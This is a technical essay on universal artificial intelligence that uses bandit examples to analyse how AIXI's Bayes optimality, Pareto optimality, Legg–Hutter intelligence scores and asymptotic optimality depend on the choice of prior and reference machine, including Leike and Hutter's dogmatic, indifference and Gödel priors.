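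Hutter's theorem shows that Bayes-optimal policies are Pareto optimal, but it leaves open whether the converse holds. In statistics, *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) gave a partial answer. It shows that, under weak conditions, for any decision rule there is a Bayes solution, a rule that minimizes average risk under some prior, whose risk is at least as low for every parameter value θ. Such results are called complete class theorems.

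In the slot machines with random payouts, the better arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 50%. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always picks an arm at random has value 0.6 at both machines. An agent that starts at random, stays with an arm after a payout and switches after a failure has value 0.622 at both, so it dominates the first agent.

Always pulling left has value 0.7 at L and 0.5 at R. It is Pareto optimal because any policy that might pull the right arm loses expected reward at L, so only always pulling left achieves 0.7 there. No prior that gives both machines positive weight makes this policy Bayes optimal, because a long enough run of failures on the left arm would make switching better. A prior with weight 1 on L and 0 on R makes it Bayes optimal. So in this class the converse of Hutter's theorem fails for the positive priors he uses and holds only if weights of zero are allowed.

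Infinite classes require other extensions of the idea of a prior. The online text *Statistical decision theory* states that, under mild conditions, every admissible rule is a generalized Bayes rule, possibly for an improper prior, whose weights have no finite sum. In 2021 Duanmu and Roy proved a version without technical conditions for rules with finite risk. Their version uses a weaker form of admissibility, which requires that no other rule improve on the given one by some fixed amount for every θ. In a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, a rule meets this condition exactly when its average risk under some prior exceeds the minimum by at most an infinitesimal amount.

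Complete class theorems support Bayesian methods by showing that a statistician can consider only Bayes rules, because for any other rule, some Bayes rule is at least as good whatever the truth is. This helps when many rules are inadmissible, since the statistician can ignore them. In the class of all computable environments, however, every policy is admissible, or Pareto optimal. Even if every Pareto optimal policy were Bayes optimal for some prior, this would not narrow the choice, because every policy would then have such a prior, including policies that never learn.

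## Bayes optimality

Pareto optimality excludes no policy in the class of all computable environments because it never weighs a loss in one environment against a gain in another. A Bayesian agent does weigh them, using its prior. A policy π is Bayes optimal for the mixture ξ if no policy has a higher value in ξ after any history:

V(π, ξ, h) = V*(ξ, h) for all h.

Values in the mixture use the posterior weights, so they reflect everything the agent has observed.

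AIXI meets this criterion by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, since no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although some may collect more reward in particular environments. How much this optimality matters depends on the prior.

### What exploration is worth to a Bayesian agent

Bayes-optimal agents do explore, but only when they expect to profit from it. Suppose the left arm of a slot machine always pays 0.3. The right arm pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent gives probability p to the first possibility. If it never tries the right arm, its value is 0.3. If it tries the right arm once and then uses the better arm, its value is

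p + (1 − p) · γ · 0.3.

With γ = 0.9, trying the right arm is better if p is above about 4.1%. At p = 0.05, the first pull of the right arm has an expected reward of 0.05, which is 0.25 less than the left arm's reward. The first step carries a tenth of the total weight, so the expected loss from exploring is 0.025. There is a 5% chance that the right arm is better, in which case the agent gains 0.7 at every later step. Those steps carry nine tenths of the weight, so the expected gain is 0.0315. The agent explores because this is larger than the loss.

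At p = 0.04 the gain is 0.0252 and the loss is 0.026, so the agent pulls left. It will do so forever, because the left arm's rewards carry no information about the right arm. More patient agents explore at lower values of p. The threshold is about 0.4% for γ = 0.99 and about 18% for γ = 0.5.

For bandits with independent arms, Gittins found in 1979 that an agent can act Bayes-optimally by calculating an index for each arm separately and pulling the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the fixed reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between receiving that reward forever and trying the arm first. For the right arm it is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), or about 0.345 if p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. The expected reward of the next pull is only 0.05, and the rest of the index comes from what the agent may learn from the pull.

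When payouts are random, a Bayes-optimal agent may give up on the better arm. Suppose the right arm pays 1 on either 80% or 10% of pulls, and the agent assigns a probability of 10% to the higher rate. With γ = 0.9, trying the right arm once is worthwhile. If that pull pays nothing, the probability of the higher rate falls to 2.4%, and the agent returns to the left arm for good. Even if the higher rate is true, the first pull fails with probability 20%, after which the agent loses an average of 0.5 per step. Its behaviour is still optimal under its prior. Orseau proved that in the class of all computable environments, no prior prevents a Bayes-optimal agent from stopping its exploration too early, as the section on asymptotic optimality explains.

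### The dogmatic prior

In these examples, the agent loses one reward when an experiment fails. It stands to lose far more by exploring if it believes that a mistake may be permanent. Leike and Hutter used this in 2015 to construct the dogmatic prior, which makes a Bayes-optimal agent follow almost any policy one chooses. The version in Leike's thesis has three steps.

1. Choose a computable deterministic policy π, a prior w with mixture ξ, and a small number ε.
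2. For each environment ν in the class, define a copy. The copy behaves exactly like ν for as long as the agent takes the actions that π prescribes. From the agent's first deviation onwards, the copy pays 0 forever. A program for the copy can run the programs for ν and π, so the copy belongs to the class too.
3. Multiply the weight of every environment by ε, and give the copy of ν an additional weight of (1 − ε) · w(ν). (If several environments have the same copy, it receives the additional weight from each of them.)

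The weights still add up to 1. If ρ is the average of the copies under the original weights w, the new mixture is ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ. Every environment keeps at least ε times its former weight, so the new prior rules out nothing that the old one allowed, and on-policy value convergence still holds.

Leike proves that π's action is the only optimal one in ξ′ after any history h that π can produce and for which V(π, ξ, h) is greater than ε. As long as the agent follows π, an environment and its copy give the same probability to every percept, so the originals keep a total weight of ε and the copies keep 1 − ε, whatever the agent observes. If the agent continues to follow π, its expected value is V(π, ξ, h) in both groups. If it deviates, it gets nothing from the copies and at most 1 from the originals, so its expected value is at most ε.

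Suppose ε = 0.05, the left arm always gives a reward of 0.3, and π always pulls left. Once the agent has learned the left arm's reward, its beliefs are as follows.

| | Weight | Value of always pulling left | Value after pulling right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 0.05 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
| Copies | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mixture ξ′ | 1 | 0.3 | at most 0.05 |

If the right arm always pays 1, the agent loses 0.7 at every step and never finds out. (This assumes that it also expected more than 0.05 from the left arm at the start, before it had learned the exact figure.) A single pull of the right arm would correct its beliefs, because all the copies predict a reward of 0 after a deviation and a reward of 1 would refute them all.

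In the earlier example, a 5% chance that the right arm pays 1 was enough to make the agent try it, because the agent could return to the left arm if the right one failed. The dogmatic agent believes there is a 95% chance that pulling the right arm would also end the left arm's payments.

Leike and Hutter's first version added a single environment that imitated the whole mixture ξ until the first deviation. This requires ξ itself to belong to the class. Adding a separate copy of each environment avoids that requirement.

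The construction also requires a class that contains the copies. If the agent considers only slot machines on which no pull affects later payouts, no choice of weights can make it expect a pull to cause a permanent loss. Leike mentions another exception, the class of ergodic MDPs, where Bayes-optimal agents learn to act optimally whatever the prior if the effective horizon grows without bound. Both exceptions depend on the agent's class, so a harmless true environment is not enough. AIXI considers all computable environments, so a dogmatic prior can keep it on the worse arm of an ordinary slot machine, or in any loop of an MDP that gives some reward.

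### When the agent breaks away

The theorem guarantees that the agent follows π only while V(π, ξ, h) is greater than ε. Below that level, the agent may do better by deviating, because it expects little from continuing to follow π. Suppose the left arm's rewards drop to 0.02 and the agent comes to expect no more than that. If a switch to the right arm has value 0.6 under the original mixture ξ, it has value 0.05 · 0.6 = 0.03 under ξ′, and the agent pulls right. If the switch has value only 0.2 under ξ, it has value 0.01 under ξ′, and the agent stays with the left arm.

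If the right arm then gives any reward, all the copies are ruled out, and the agent has the same beliefs as if it had started with ξ. If it gives none, the copies gain weight, but the agent may still go back to the left arm, because the original environments, in which that arm may keep giving reward, retain some weight.

With a smaller ε, the agent keeps following the policy even when it expects lower rewards from it. With ε = 0.001, it could prefer to deviate only if it expected 0.001 or less from the left arm. If a policy's rewards in the true environment stay well above zero, some ε is small enough that the agent never deviates.

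### Priors under which every policy is optimal

The indifference prior, also due to Leike and Hutter, makes every policy Bayes optimal for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps, whose discount weights are zero after step m.

The construction for two actions starts from a universal Turing machine that runs the programs for the environments. A modified machine runs the same programs but first reads m additional bits, one for each step of the agent's life. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the program. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so the agent in effect believes that a fair coin decides at every step whether its action is swapped.

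For example, a slot machine's left arm might always pay 1 and its right arm always pay 0. Under the modified prior, each arm has a 50% chance of being the one that pays at any given step. If a left pull pays, the agent can infer that the actions were not swapped at that step, but they still have a 50% chance of being swapped at the next one, so past results don't help it choose.

The same is true of every other environment in the class. The percepts have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same value and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. If there are more than two actions, the modified machine shifts the action cyclically by a random amount. It must be built for a particular lifetime m, because it passes actions on unchanged from step m + 1 onward.

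If an agent has a finite lifetime of m steps, then for any deterministic policy π, some dogmatic prior makes π's action the only optimal one after every history that π can produce within that lifetime. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many such histories, so the values V(π, ξ, h) have a minimum, which is positive. If ε is below this minimum, the agent never has a reason to deviate from π. The policy does not have to be computable, because a program can store its actions for m steps in a table.

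Bayes optimality for some prior is therefore no more selective than Pareto optimality in this case. A policy that ignores all its percepts satisfies this criterion, and so does one that pulls the left arm on prime-numbered steps.

Leike and Hutter prove a slightly weaker result for agents that live forever. For any computable policy π and any tolerance, there is a prior whose Bayes-optimal policies have values within that tolerance of π's in every environment. The agent only needs to follow π for one effective horizon.

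### Why prediction is less sensitive to the prior

Hutter's AIXI inherits its dependence on a universal Turing machine from the theory of prediction, where this dependence does limited harm. A universal predictor makes at most K(x) errors on a computable binary sequence x, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program for x on the predictor's machine. If a second machine can run the first machine's programs with c additional bits, the predictor that uses the second machine makes at most K(x) + c errors.

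According to Leike, the machine for the dogmatic prior needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run the original machine's programs, which is 5 bits for ε = 0.05. Changing to that machine raises a predictor's error bound by only 5 errors in total, but it can reduce an agent's reward by 0.7 at every step.

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so each wrong prediction is evidence against the hypotheses behind it. But an agent may be wrong only about actions it never takes. The dogmatic agent correctly predicts its rewards of 0.3, and because it never tries the right arm, its false belief about that arm never leads to a wrong prediction.

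An agent that learns only through rewards can do badly even at a prediction task. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 otherwise, and π is right only on every third bit. With γ = 0.9, the value of following π never falls below about 0.3, so a dogmatic prior with a small enough ε keeps the agent following π. The agent then predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while guessing by coin toss would get half of them right on average.

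The agent does better if it maximizes only the next reward. It learns that π fails on two bits out of three, and on those bits it expects no reward from following π, so it expects to lose nothing by trying the other prediction. The more patient agent keeps following π because it expects that deviating could lose it the rewards on later bits.

The guarantee for predictors is also limited, because a constant number of additional errors is harmless in an infinite sequence but may exceed the number of predictions a predictor ever makes. The machine for the indifference prior has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime, so the error bound for a predictor that uses it guarantees nothing during that time. Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural, and the next section discusses what a natural machine would be.

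### Optimality relative to beliefs

A defender of Bayes optimality can reply that the dogmatic agent's beliefs are at fault. If there were a 95% chance that pulling right ends all rewards, keeping the 0.3 would be sensible. On this view, Bayes optimality is a norm for how to act given one's beliefs, and it was never meant to assess the beliefs themselves.

The copies also belong to the class, and the obedient agent does well in all of them. If the true environment is an original in which the right arm always gives a reward of 1, an agent that stays on the left loses 0.7 per step. If it is a copy, an agent that pulls right loses 0.3 per step. Pulling right is therefore better exactly when the originals have a total weight above 0.3. Nothing the agent can observe while pulling left is evidence about that weight, so the weight has to come from the prior.

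In the two-action example, no policy can guarantee success, so criteria that require success in the true environment cannot determine which action to take. Under Bayes optimality, however, an agent with weight 0.7 on μ₁ should take β, which has an expected value of 0.7 compared with 0.3 for α.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning theory of agents, argues from cases like this that when a prior includes traps, Bayes optimality, or something close to it, is the only obvious natural requirement. A class of environments with traps is generally unlearnable, which means that even a very patient agent expects to get substantially less reward than if it had known the environment from the start. Some classes with traps are learnable because the agent can investigate safely before it commits. For example, if a sign next to the two actions marked which one was the trap, a patient agent would lose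 almost nothing by reading it first.

Kosoy also points out that what counts as a trap depends on how one divides uncertainty between the agent and the world. Suppose there is only one environment, which tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether α or β leads to reward 1 forever. The optimal value in this environment is 1/2, and both actions reach it, so neither is a mistake. An agent that instead gives weight 1/2 to each of the environments μ₁ and μ₂ makes the same predictions, but in each environment the optimal value is 1 and one action leads into a trap. The two cases differ under regret and the other criteria based on V*, but not under Bayes optimality, which depends only on the mixture.

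This defence makes Bayes optimality coherent, but it requires giving up Hutter's claim that AIXI is unbiased and has no adjustable parameters. If the prior may encode any fear, the agent's behaviour depends largely on the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a "relative theory of intelligence".

Kosoy herself doubts that a purely Bayesian standard captures what people mean by intelligence. An agent that finds it plausible that raising its left arm leads to hell will never raise the arm, and so will never learn otherwise. This hypothesis is simple enough that a simple prior can give it non-negligible weight. She thinks an adequate theory should explain why intelligent agents succeed in the actual world rather than treat their success as a coincidence. One answer is that evolution selects, from many priors, the ones that work. That would explain why animals have useful beliefs,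 but the designer of an artificial agent would still need another way to choose a prior.

A common remedy for bad priors is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the example of the dogmatic prior and recommends additional exploration, such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But an agent that explores more than its prior warrants is no longer Bayes optimal. For the dogmatic agent, pulling the right arm lowers its expected value from 0.3 to at most 0.05, so exploring is a serious mistake by its own beliefs. Recommending it therefore relies on a different prior or on a criterion other than Bayes optimality.

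A prior that discourages exploration can also be useful. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give their agent such a prior. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, for some large L. If L = 100 and familiar behaviour yields 0.9, the agent rejects a new plan that yields 1 with probability 99% and −100 with probability 1%, because the plan's expected value is −0.01. This works similarly to the dogmatic prior, except that the agent learns which behaviour is safe from its own experience and from trusted mentors who sometimes take over.

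### Missing probability

Even with the prior fixed, the designer must still choose how to define value. AIXI's class includes environments that may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the next percept can sum to less than one. The usual definition of value counts the missing rewards as zero. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as complete ignorance about what comes next.

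In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. With discount weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 has a value of 1, and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If one instead ignores the missing probability and rescales the rest to add up to 1, action 2 gives a reward of 2 at every step, so always taking it has a value of 2 and the ranking reverses.

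Ignoring the missing probability is one way to treat it as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter study a more cautious way, the Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst about whatever the prediction leaves open. They prove that it gives the same values as the usual definition for ordinary sums of non-negative rewards. It may give different values when the agent has goals other than reward.

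None of this removes the dogmatic prior. After a deviation, the copies keep producing percepts, all with reward 0, so no probability is missing.

### The cost of computing a Bayes-optimal policy

AIXI is incomputable, but even in small finite problems, traps can make Bayes-optimal policies very hard to find. Kosoy considers priors given as an explicit list of small MDPs. Without traps, a version of Thompson sampling is nearly Bayes-optimal for patient agents and runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This fails when there are traps, because an agent that keeps acting on randomly drawn hypotheses will eventually enter a trap.

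Kosoy reports that the problem is NP-hard with traps, even if every environment on the list is deterministic. No known algorithm solves all instances of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty remains for approximate solutions if the permitted error is smaller than roughly one divided by the number of environments.

Turning a logic puzzle into a decision problem with traps shows why. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of n switches meets all of m conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". This is a standard NP-hard problem.

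1. Define one environment for each condition, and give each of them prior weight 1/m.
2. In every environment, the agent sets the n switches one after another during the first n steps. It receives no reward and no information during this time, and it cannot change a switch later.
3. From then on, the environment pays 1 forever if the setting meets its condition, and 0 forever if not.

A policy whose setting meets k of the m conditions has value γⁿ · k/m in the mixture. The best value is γⁿ if the puzzle has a solution and at most γⁿ · (1 − 1/m) otherwise. An algorithm that always finds a policy within less than γⁿ/m of the best value would therefore solve every such puzzle. For a patient agent, γⁿ is close to 1, so the permitted error is about 1/m.

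The difficulty disappears if the agent may reset the switches. It can then choose a setting that meets the first condition, see whether it gets a reward, and move on to the second condition if it doesn't. After at most m attempts it has found a setting that gives a reward, without having solved the puzzle, and a patient agent loses very little in the meantime.

Kosoy adds that it is NP-hard even to check whether a given prior with traps is learnable. She therefore looks for restricted kinds of priors for which an agent can tell in advance which actions are safe. In one of her proposals, each hypothesis comes with a list of actions known to be safe. The agent explores only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible, so more actions become available as it rules out hypotheses.

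## Balanced Pareto optimality and maximal intelligence scores

A policy is Pareto optimal if every rival that gains in one environment loses in another, however small the loss. In 2002 Hutter added a stricter condition that takes the size of gains and losses into account. A policy π is balanced Pareto optimal for the prior w if, for every rival π′,

Σ w(ν) · (V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)) ≥ 0.

A rival may still do better in some environments, but its weighted losses elsewhere are at least as large as its weighted gains. If it loses in only one environment λ, its gain in another environment η is at most w(λ)/w(η) times that loss. Under AIXI's prior, this ratio is 1,024 if the shortest program for η is ten bits longer than the one for λ. A rival that loses 0.0005 in the simpler environment could therefore gain up to 0.512 in the more complex one. If it instead loses 0.5 in the more complex environment,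 it could gain at most about 0.0005 in the simpler one.

### The Legg–Hutter score

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence. They had collected definitions of intelligence from many academic fields and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Legg–Hutter score of a policy is its average value over the class, weighted by the prior:

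Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

Legg and Hutter used the weights 2^(−K(ν)) and no explicit discounting. Leike allows any positive prior and uses discounted values.

A policy has the highest score exactly when it is balanced Pareto optimal. Values in a mixture are weighted averages, so Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), and therefore

Σ w(ν) · (V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)) = V(π, ξ) − V(π′, ξ) = Υ(π) − Υ(π′).

The left side is non-negative for every rival if and only if no rival has a higher score. So both criteria require an agent to have the highest value in the mixture only at the start of the interaction, while Bayes optimality requires this after every history, including those the agent's own actions rule out. For example, an agent that never pulls a certain arm can have the maximal score no matter what it would do after pulling it.

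All scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. AIXI has the highest score under its own prior. An agent that minimizes expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, has the lowest. Neither agent is computable, but a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to either score by storing enough of the agent's initial actions in a table. With γ = 0.9, a table covering the first 29 steps brings the policy within 0.05 of the score.

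### What the weights decide

In the two-action example, suppose the prior gives weight q to μ₁ and 1 − q to μ₂. A policy that takes α with probability p has the score q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

| Weight on μ₁ | Score of α | Score of β | Score of a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The best first action is β if μ₁ has weight 0.6 and α if it has weight 0.4. With equal weights, every policy scores 0.5. Every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, so which one is best depends only on the weights.

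A prior over all computable environments can be just as one-sided. Leike and Hutter put weight 0.999 on an environment in which starting with α leads to reward 1 forever and starting with β leads to reward 0 forever, and spread the remaining 0.001 over the whole class. Every deterministic policy then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. An agent that starts with α and never learns anything therefore scores higher than one that starts with β and does well in every other environment.

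### An AIXI that scores close to the minimum

Leike and Hutter proved three results about how much the score can change with the prior. One is that for any prior w used to compute the score and any ε > 0, there is another prior such that an AIXI agent built on it scores within ε of the minimum under w.

The proof uses a table of what the reward-minimizing agent for w does in its first k steps. A policy that follows this table is computable, so a strong enough dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow the policy for all k steps. For γ = 0.9 and k = 29, this puts AIXI's score under w within 0.05 of the lowest possible.

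### A trap for the first action

The same agent can also score differently under different priors. For any deterministic AIXI and any ε > 0, there is a prior under which it scores at most ε while some other policy scores at least 1 − ε. The proof uses only the agent's first action.

1. Let a be the first action of an AIXI built on the mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that pays 0 forever if the first action is a, and 1 forever otherwise. It is computable, because a program for it has to store only one action.
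3. Let the new mixture be ξ′ = (1 − ε)ν + εξ. Every environment in the class keeps a positive weight.
4. AIXI gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its score under the new prior is at most ε. A policy with any other first action gets 1 in ν, so its score is at least 1 − ε.

The same argument applies to any other deterministic policy. It therefore shows that no deterministic agent keeps a high score under every prior, not that AIXI is worse than other agents.

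### A prior that favours doing nothing

Every computable policy π scores within ε of the maximum under some prior. Under the dogmatic prior for π, the policy scores V(π, ξ), its value in the original mixture. Any other policy gets at most 1 in the original environments, which have weight ε, and at most V(π, ξ) in the copies. Its score is therefore at most ε + (1 − ε) · V(π, ξ), which exceeds π's score by less than ε.

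The policy may be to do nothing. Suppose an idle agent has value 0.3 in ξ and ε = 0.01. Under the dogmatic prior, the idle agent scores 0.3, no policy scores more than 0.307, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at most 0.01.

A simpler way to bring a policy within ε of the maximum is to put weight 1 − ε on the environment that always gives reward 0. Every policy then scores at most ε, so their scores differ very little. The dogmatic prior has a stronger effect, since it makes the idle agent score far higher than any agent that starts by doing something.

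### Compiler length as a test of naturalness

One objection is that nobody would choose such priors. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, but it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* illustrates this with the record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine with random input prints this string with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints the string if its input is 0, and passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine if the input starts with 1. The second machine is also universal, but it prints the string with a probability of more than 1/2.

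The second machine needs only one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to run the second machine's programs, because those bits have to include the string. The extra bits act as a compiler. A possible test for a natural machine is to require a short compiler for it on some reference machine U, as Hutter proposed, and also a short compiler for U on the natural machine. Leike gives upper bounds on both lengths for his three bad priors. In these bounds, K(·) is the length of the shortest program on U.

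| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on U | Bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(PA) + a constant | 0 |

The Gödel prior targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl uses a policy only if it can prove, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), that the policy's stated value is attainable. Leike's machine searches for a contradiction in PA while it runs, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If PA is consistent, the machine never finds one and always gives the same output as U. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot verify any policy on this machine.

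The test works well against the indifference prior, which needs a million extra bits for a lifetime of a million steps. It is much weaker against the dogmatic prior, because a policy that always repeats one action has a very short program, and ε = 0.001 adds only ten bits. The test may therefore admit a dogmatic prior under which the agent should do nothing, although it excludes those built on complicated policies.

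The first-action trap needs an even shorter compiler. A machine can read seven bits, run U on the rest of the input if all seven are 1, and otherwise run the trap environment ν. Its prior gives ν a weight of at least 127/128. An AIXI built on U scores at most 1/128 under this prior, while a policy with a different first action scores at least 127/128. If the machine reads only one bit, AIXI still scores below 1/2 and every policy with a different first action scores above 1/2. Limiting the number of bits the machine needs to run U therefore cannot protect AIXI's rank. A limit on the number of bits U needs to run the machine would have to be strict enough to exclude a short description of the trap.

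Leike himself objects that the test only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a reference machine. If we take Müller's second machine as the reference, it passes the test perfectly, and the ordinary machine fails by about a million bits in one direction.

### A random walk over machines

Müller tried to do without a reference machine. In his framework, one computer emulates another if, after receiving some initial string of bits, it treats all further input as the other would. Feeding random bits to a universal computer therefore produces a random walk among computers. If one of the two possible bits would lead to a computer that is no longer universal, the walk takes the other. Unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so the walk should rarely visit them. If the walk had a stationary distribution, the long-run share of time spent at each computer would be a natural weight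 for that computer.

Müller proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. He constructed a sequence of computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M₁ reads one bit, M₂ reads two, and Mᵢ reads i bits. If these are all 0, the walk goes to a fixed universal computer, and otherwise it moves on to the next member of the sequence. The probability of moving on forever is

1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.289.

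So a walk that starts at M₁ has at least this probability of never returning, but a stationary distribution would require it to return with certainty. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus because each computer in the sequence mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a fixed string u resets every computer in the set to the same state. If u is ten bits long, the walk spends at least 1/1,024 of its time in that state. But someone has to choose u and the computer to which it resets the others. Müller also proved that if one set has a stationary distribution, so does every set obtained from it by renaming the output strings with a computable rule. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one set of names over another, so he concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on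 the machine must fail.

The names of actions matter too. In the two-action example, swapping the names α and β turns μ₁ into μ₂. A prior that doesn't depend on names must therefore give the two environments equal weight, so every policy scores 0.5.

Another kind of symmetry concerns rewards. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal by Legg and Joel Veness to choose a symmetric prior, so that a random agent scores exactly 1/2. One way to do this is to pair every environment with a mirror image of equal weight that gives a reward of 1 − r wherever the original gives r. This cancels the effect of the first-action trap, because the trap's mirror image rewards the action that the trap punishes.

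But which agent is best can still depend on the choice of symmetric prior. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at the first step, and then 1 at every later step if the second action is α and 0 if it is β. Its mirror image gives 0 at the first step, and then 0 at every later step if the second action is α and 1 if it is β. An agent whose prior puts nearly all its weight on this pair learns from the first reward which action to take next. If we swap α and β in both environments, we get another symmetric prior, under which the same agent always chooses the wrong action. With γ = 0.9, it scores about 0.05 under the new prior, and the best policy scores about 0.95.

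### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025), a paper on universal prediction, compares two conditions on the reference machine. Kolmogorov's condition requires that the machine's shortest descriptions be at most a constant longer than those of any other machine. Solomonoff's stricter condition requires that the machine can imitate any other after reading a suitable prefix. But Müller's second machine meets even the stricter condition, because it can imitate any machine the ordinary one can by using a prefix one bit longer.

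Another option is to average over machines by putting a prior on them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that, if this prior includes all universal machines, the method yields the same class of priors over sequences as ordinary Solomonoff induction. The arbitrary choice of a machine becomes an arbitrary choice of weights on machines. The paper therefore gives a partial answer to the question of natural machines: a class of machines with desirable properties cannot permit arbitrary weights, because any class of priors that permits arbitrary reweighting includes the bad priors that Leike and Hutter constructed.

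One can also choose the machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a simple "Schelling point" machine, one that people would converge on because it stands out. Each person's knowledge and preferred programming languages go into a separate oracle, a string of data that the machine can consult. The paper's bounds explicitly account for the oracle's influence, which makes hidden assumptions easier to see. The paper argues that with a suitable machine the constants stay small and the exact choice matters little. That is reasonable for prediction, where a few extra bits add only a few errors, but in the first-action trap seven bits can reduce an agent's score from near the maximum to almost nothing.

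*Realism about the external world* (2026) instead counts as predictions of its theory only those that hold for every universal machine. Some results about agents meet this standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that a universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine, but proves that, for every machine, the prior includes universes in which agent and environment share a great deal of structure. No recommendation for an agent's first action meets the standard, however, because for each first action there is a machine whose prior makes that action almost the worst choice.

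### Universal optimality or a relative theory

Hutter wrote in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." He also considered balanced Pareto optimality stricter than Pareto optimality, and the two-action example shows that this is true for a fixed prior. But AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal only for the prior it was built on. The first-action trap shows that AIXI is not universally optimal in the sense that it keeps the highest score whichever universal machine defines the weights.

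Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because no optimality result for it is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. Their proofs count against Hutter's claim of optimality in general, even though they use priors designed to cause failure and an AIXI built on an ordinary machine may well learn quickly in the environments people care about. Leike also points out that without further assumptions on the prior, one cannot even prove that AIXI succeeds at every bandit problem.

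A relative score can still be useful. Once people agree on the weights, it ranks all policies, and AIXI comes first. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI. But using it as one requires justifying the weights, and neither compiler length nor Müller's random walk justifies them without a prior choice of machines.

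## Asymptotic optimality and why Bayes-optimal agents miss it

An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) goes to zero on its own history in every environment μ of the class, however little weight the agent gives μ. In the class of all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal, whatever its prior.

### Four forms

The gap is random, because both the environment and the agent may be random, and it can go to zero in several senses. Lattimore and Hutter defined a strong and a weak form of asymptotic optimality in 2011, and Leike distinguishes two more. An example with two agents, each playing a two-armed slot machine, shows how the forms differ. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and both agents already know which arm is better.

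Agent A pulls the worse arm at steps that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) and the better arm at all other steps. Its rewards begin 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The gap is at least 0.1 at each power of two, so the gap does not converge to zero. But these steps become rarer, so the average gap falls from about 0.007 over the first 1,000 steps to less than 0.00002 over the first million.

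Agent B divides time into periods, with period n running from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. In period n, it pulls only the worse arm with probability 1/n, which makes the period bad, and otherwise pulls only the better arm. The probability of a bad period is 1/10 for steps 1,024 to 2,047 and keeps falling. But because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the agent has infinitely many bad periods with probability 1. By the end of each bad period, it has spent at least about half its steps on the worse arm, so its average gap is again around 1/2 or more.

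| Form | What must go to zero | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | the gap, with probability 1 | no | no |
| In mean | the expected gap | no | yes |
| In probability | the probability that the gap exceeds ε, for every ε > 0 | no | yes |
| Weak | the average gap over the first t steps, with probability 1 | yes | no |

The forms in mean and in probability are equivalent because the gap lies between 0 and 1. The strong form implies all the others. Agents A and B show that the weak form and the form in mean do not imply each other. Both forms allow infinitely many serious mistakes, but the weak form limits the share of time the agent spends on them, while the form in mean limits their probability.

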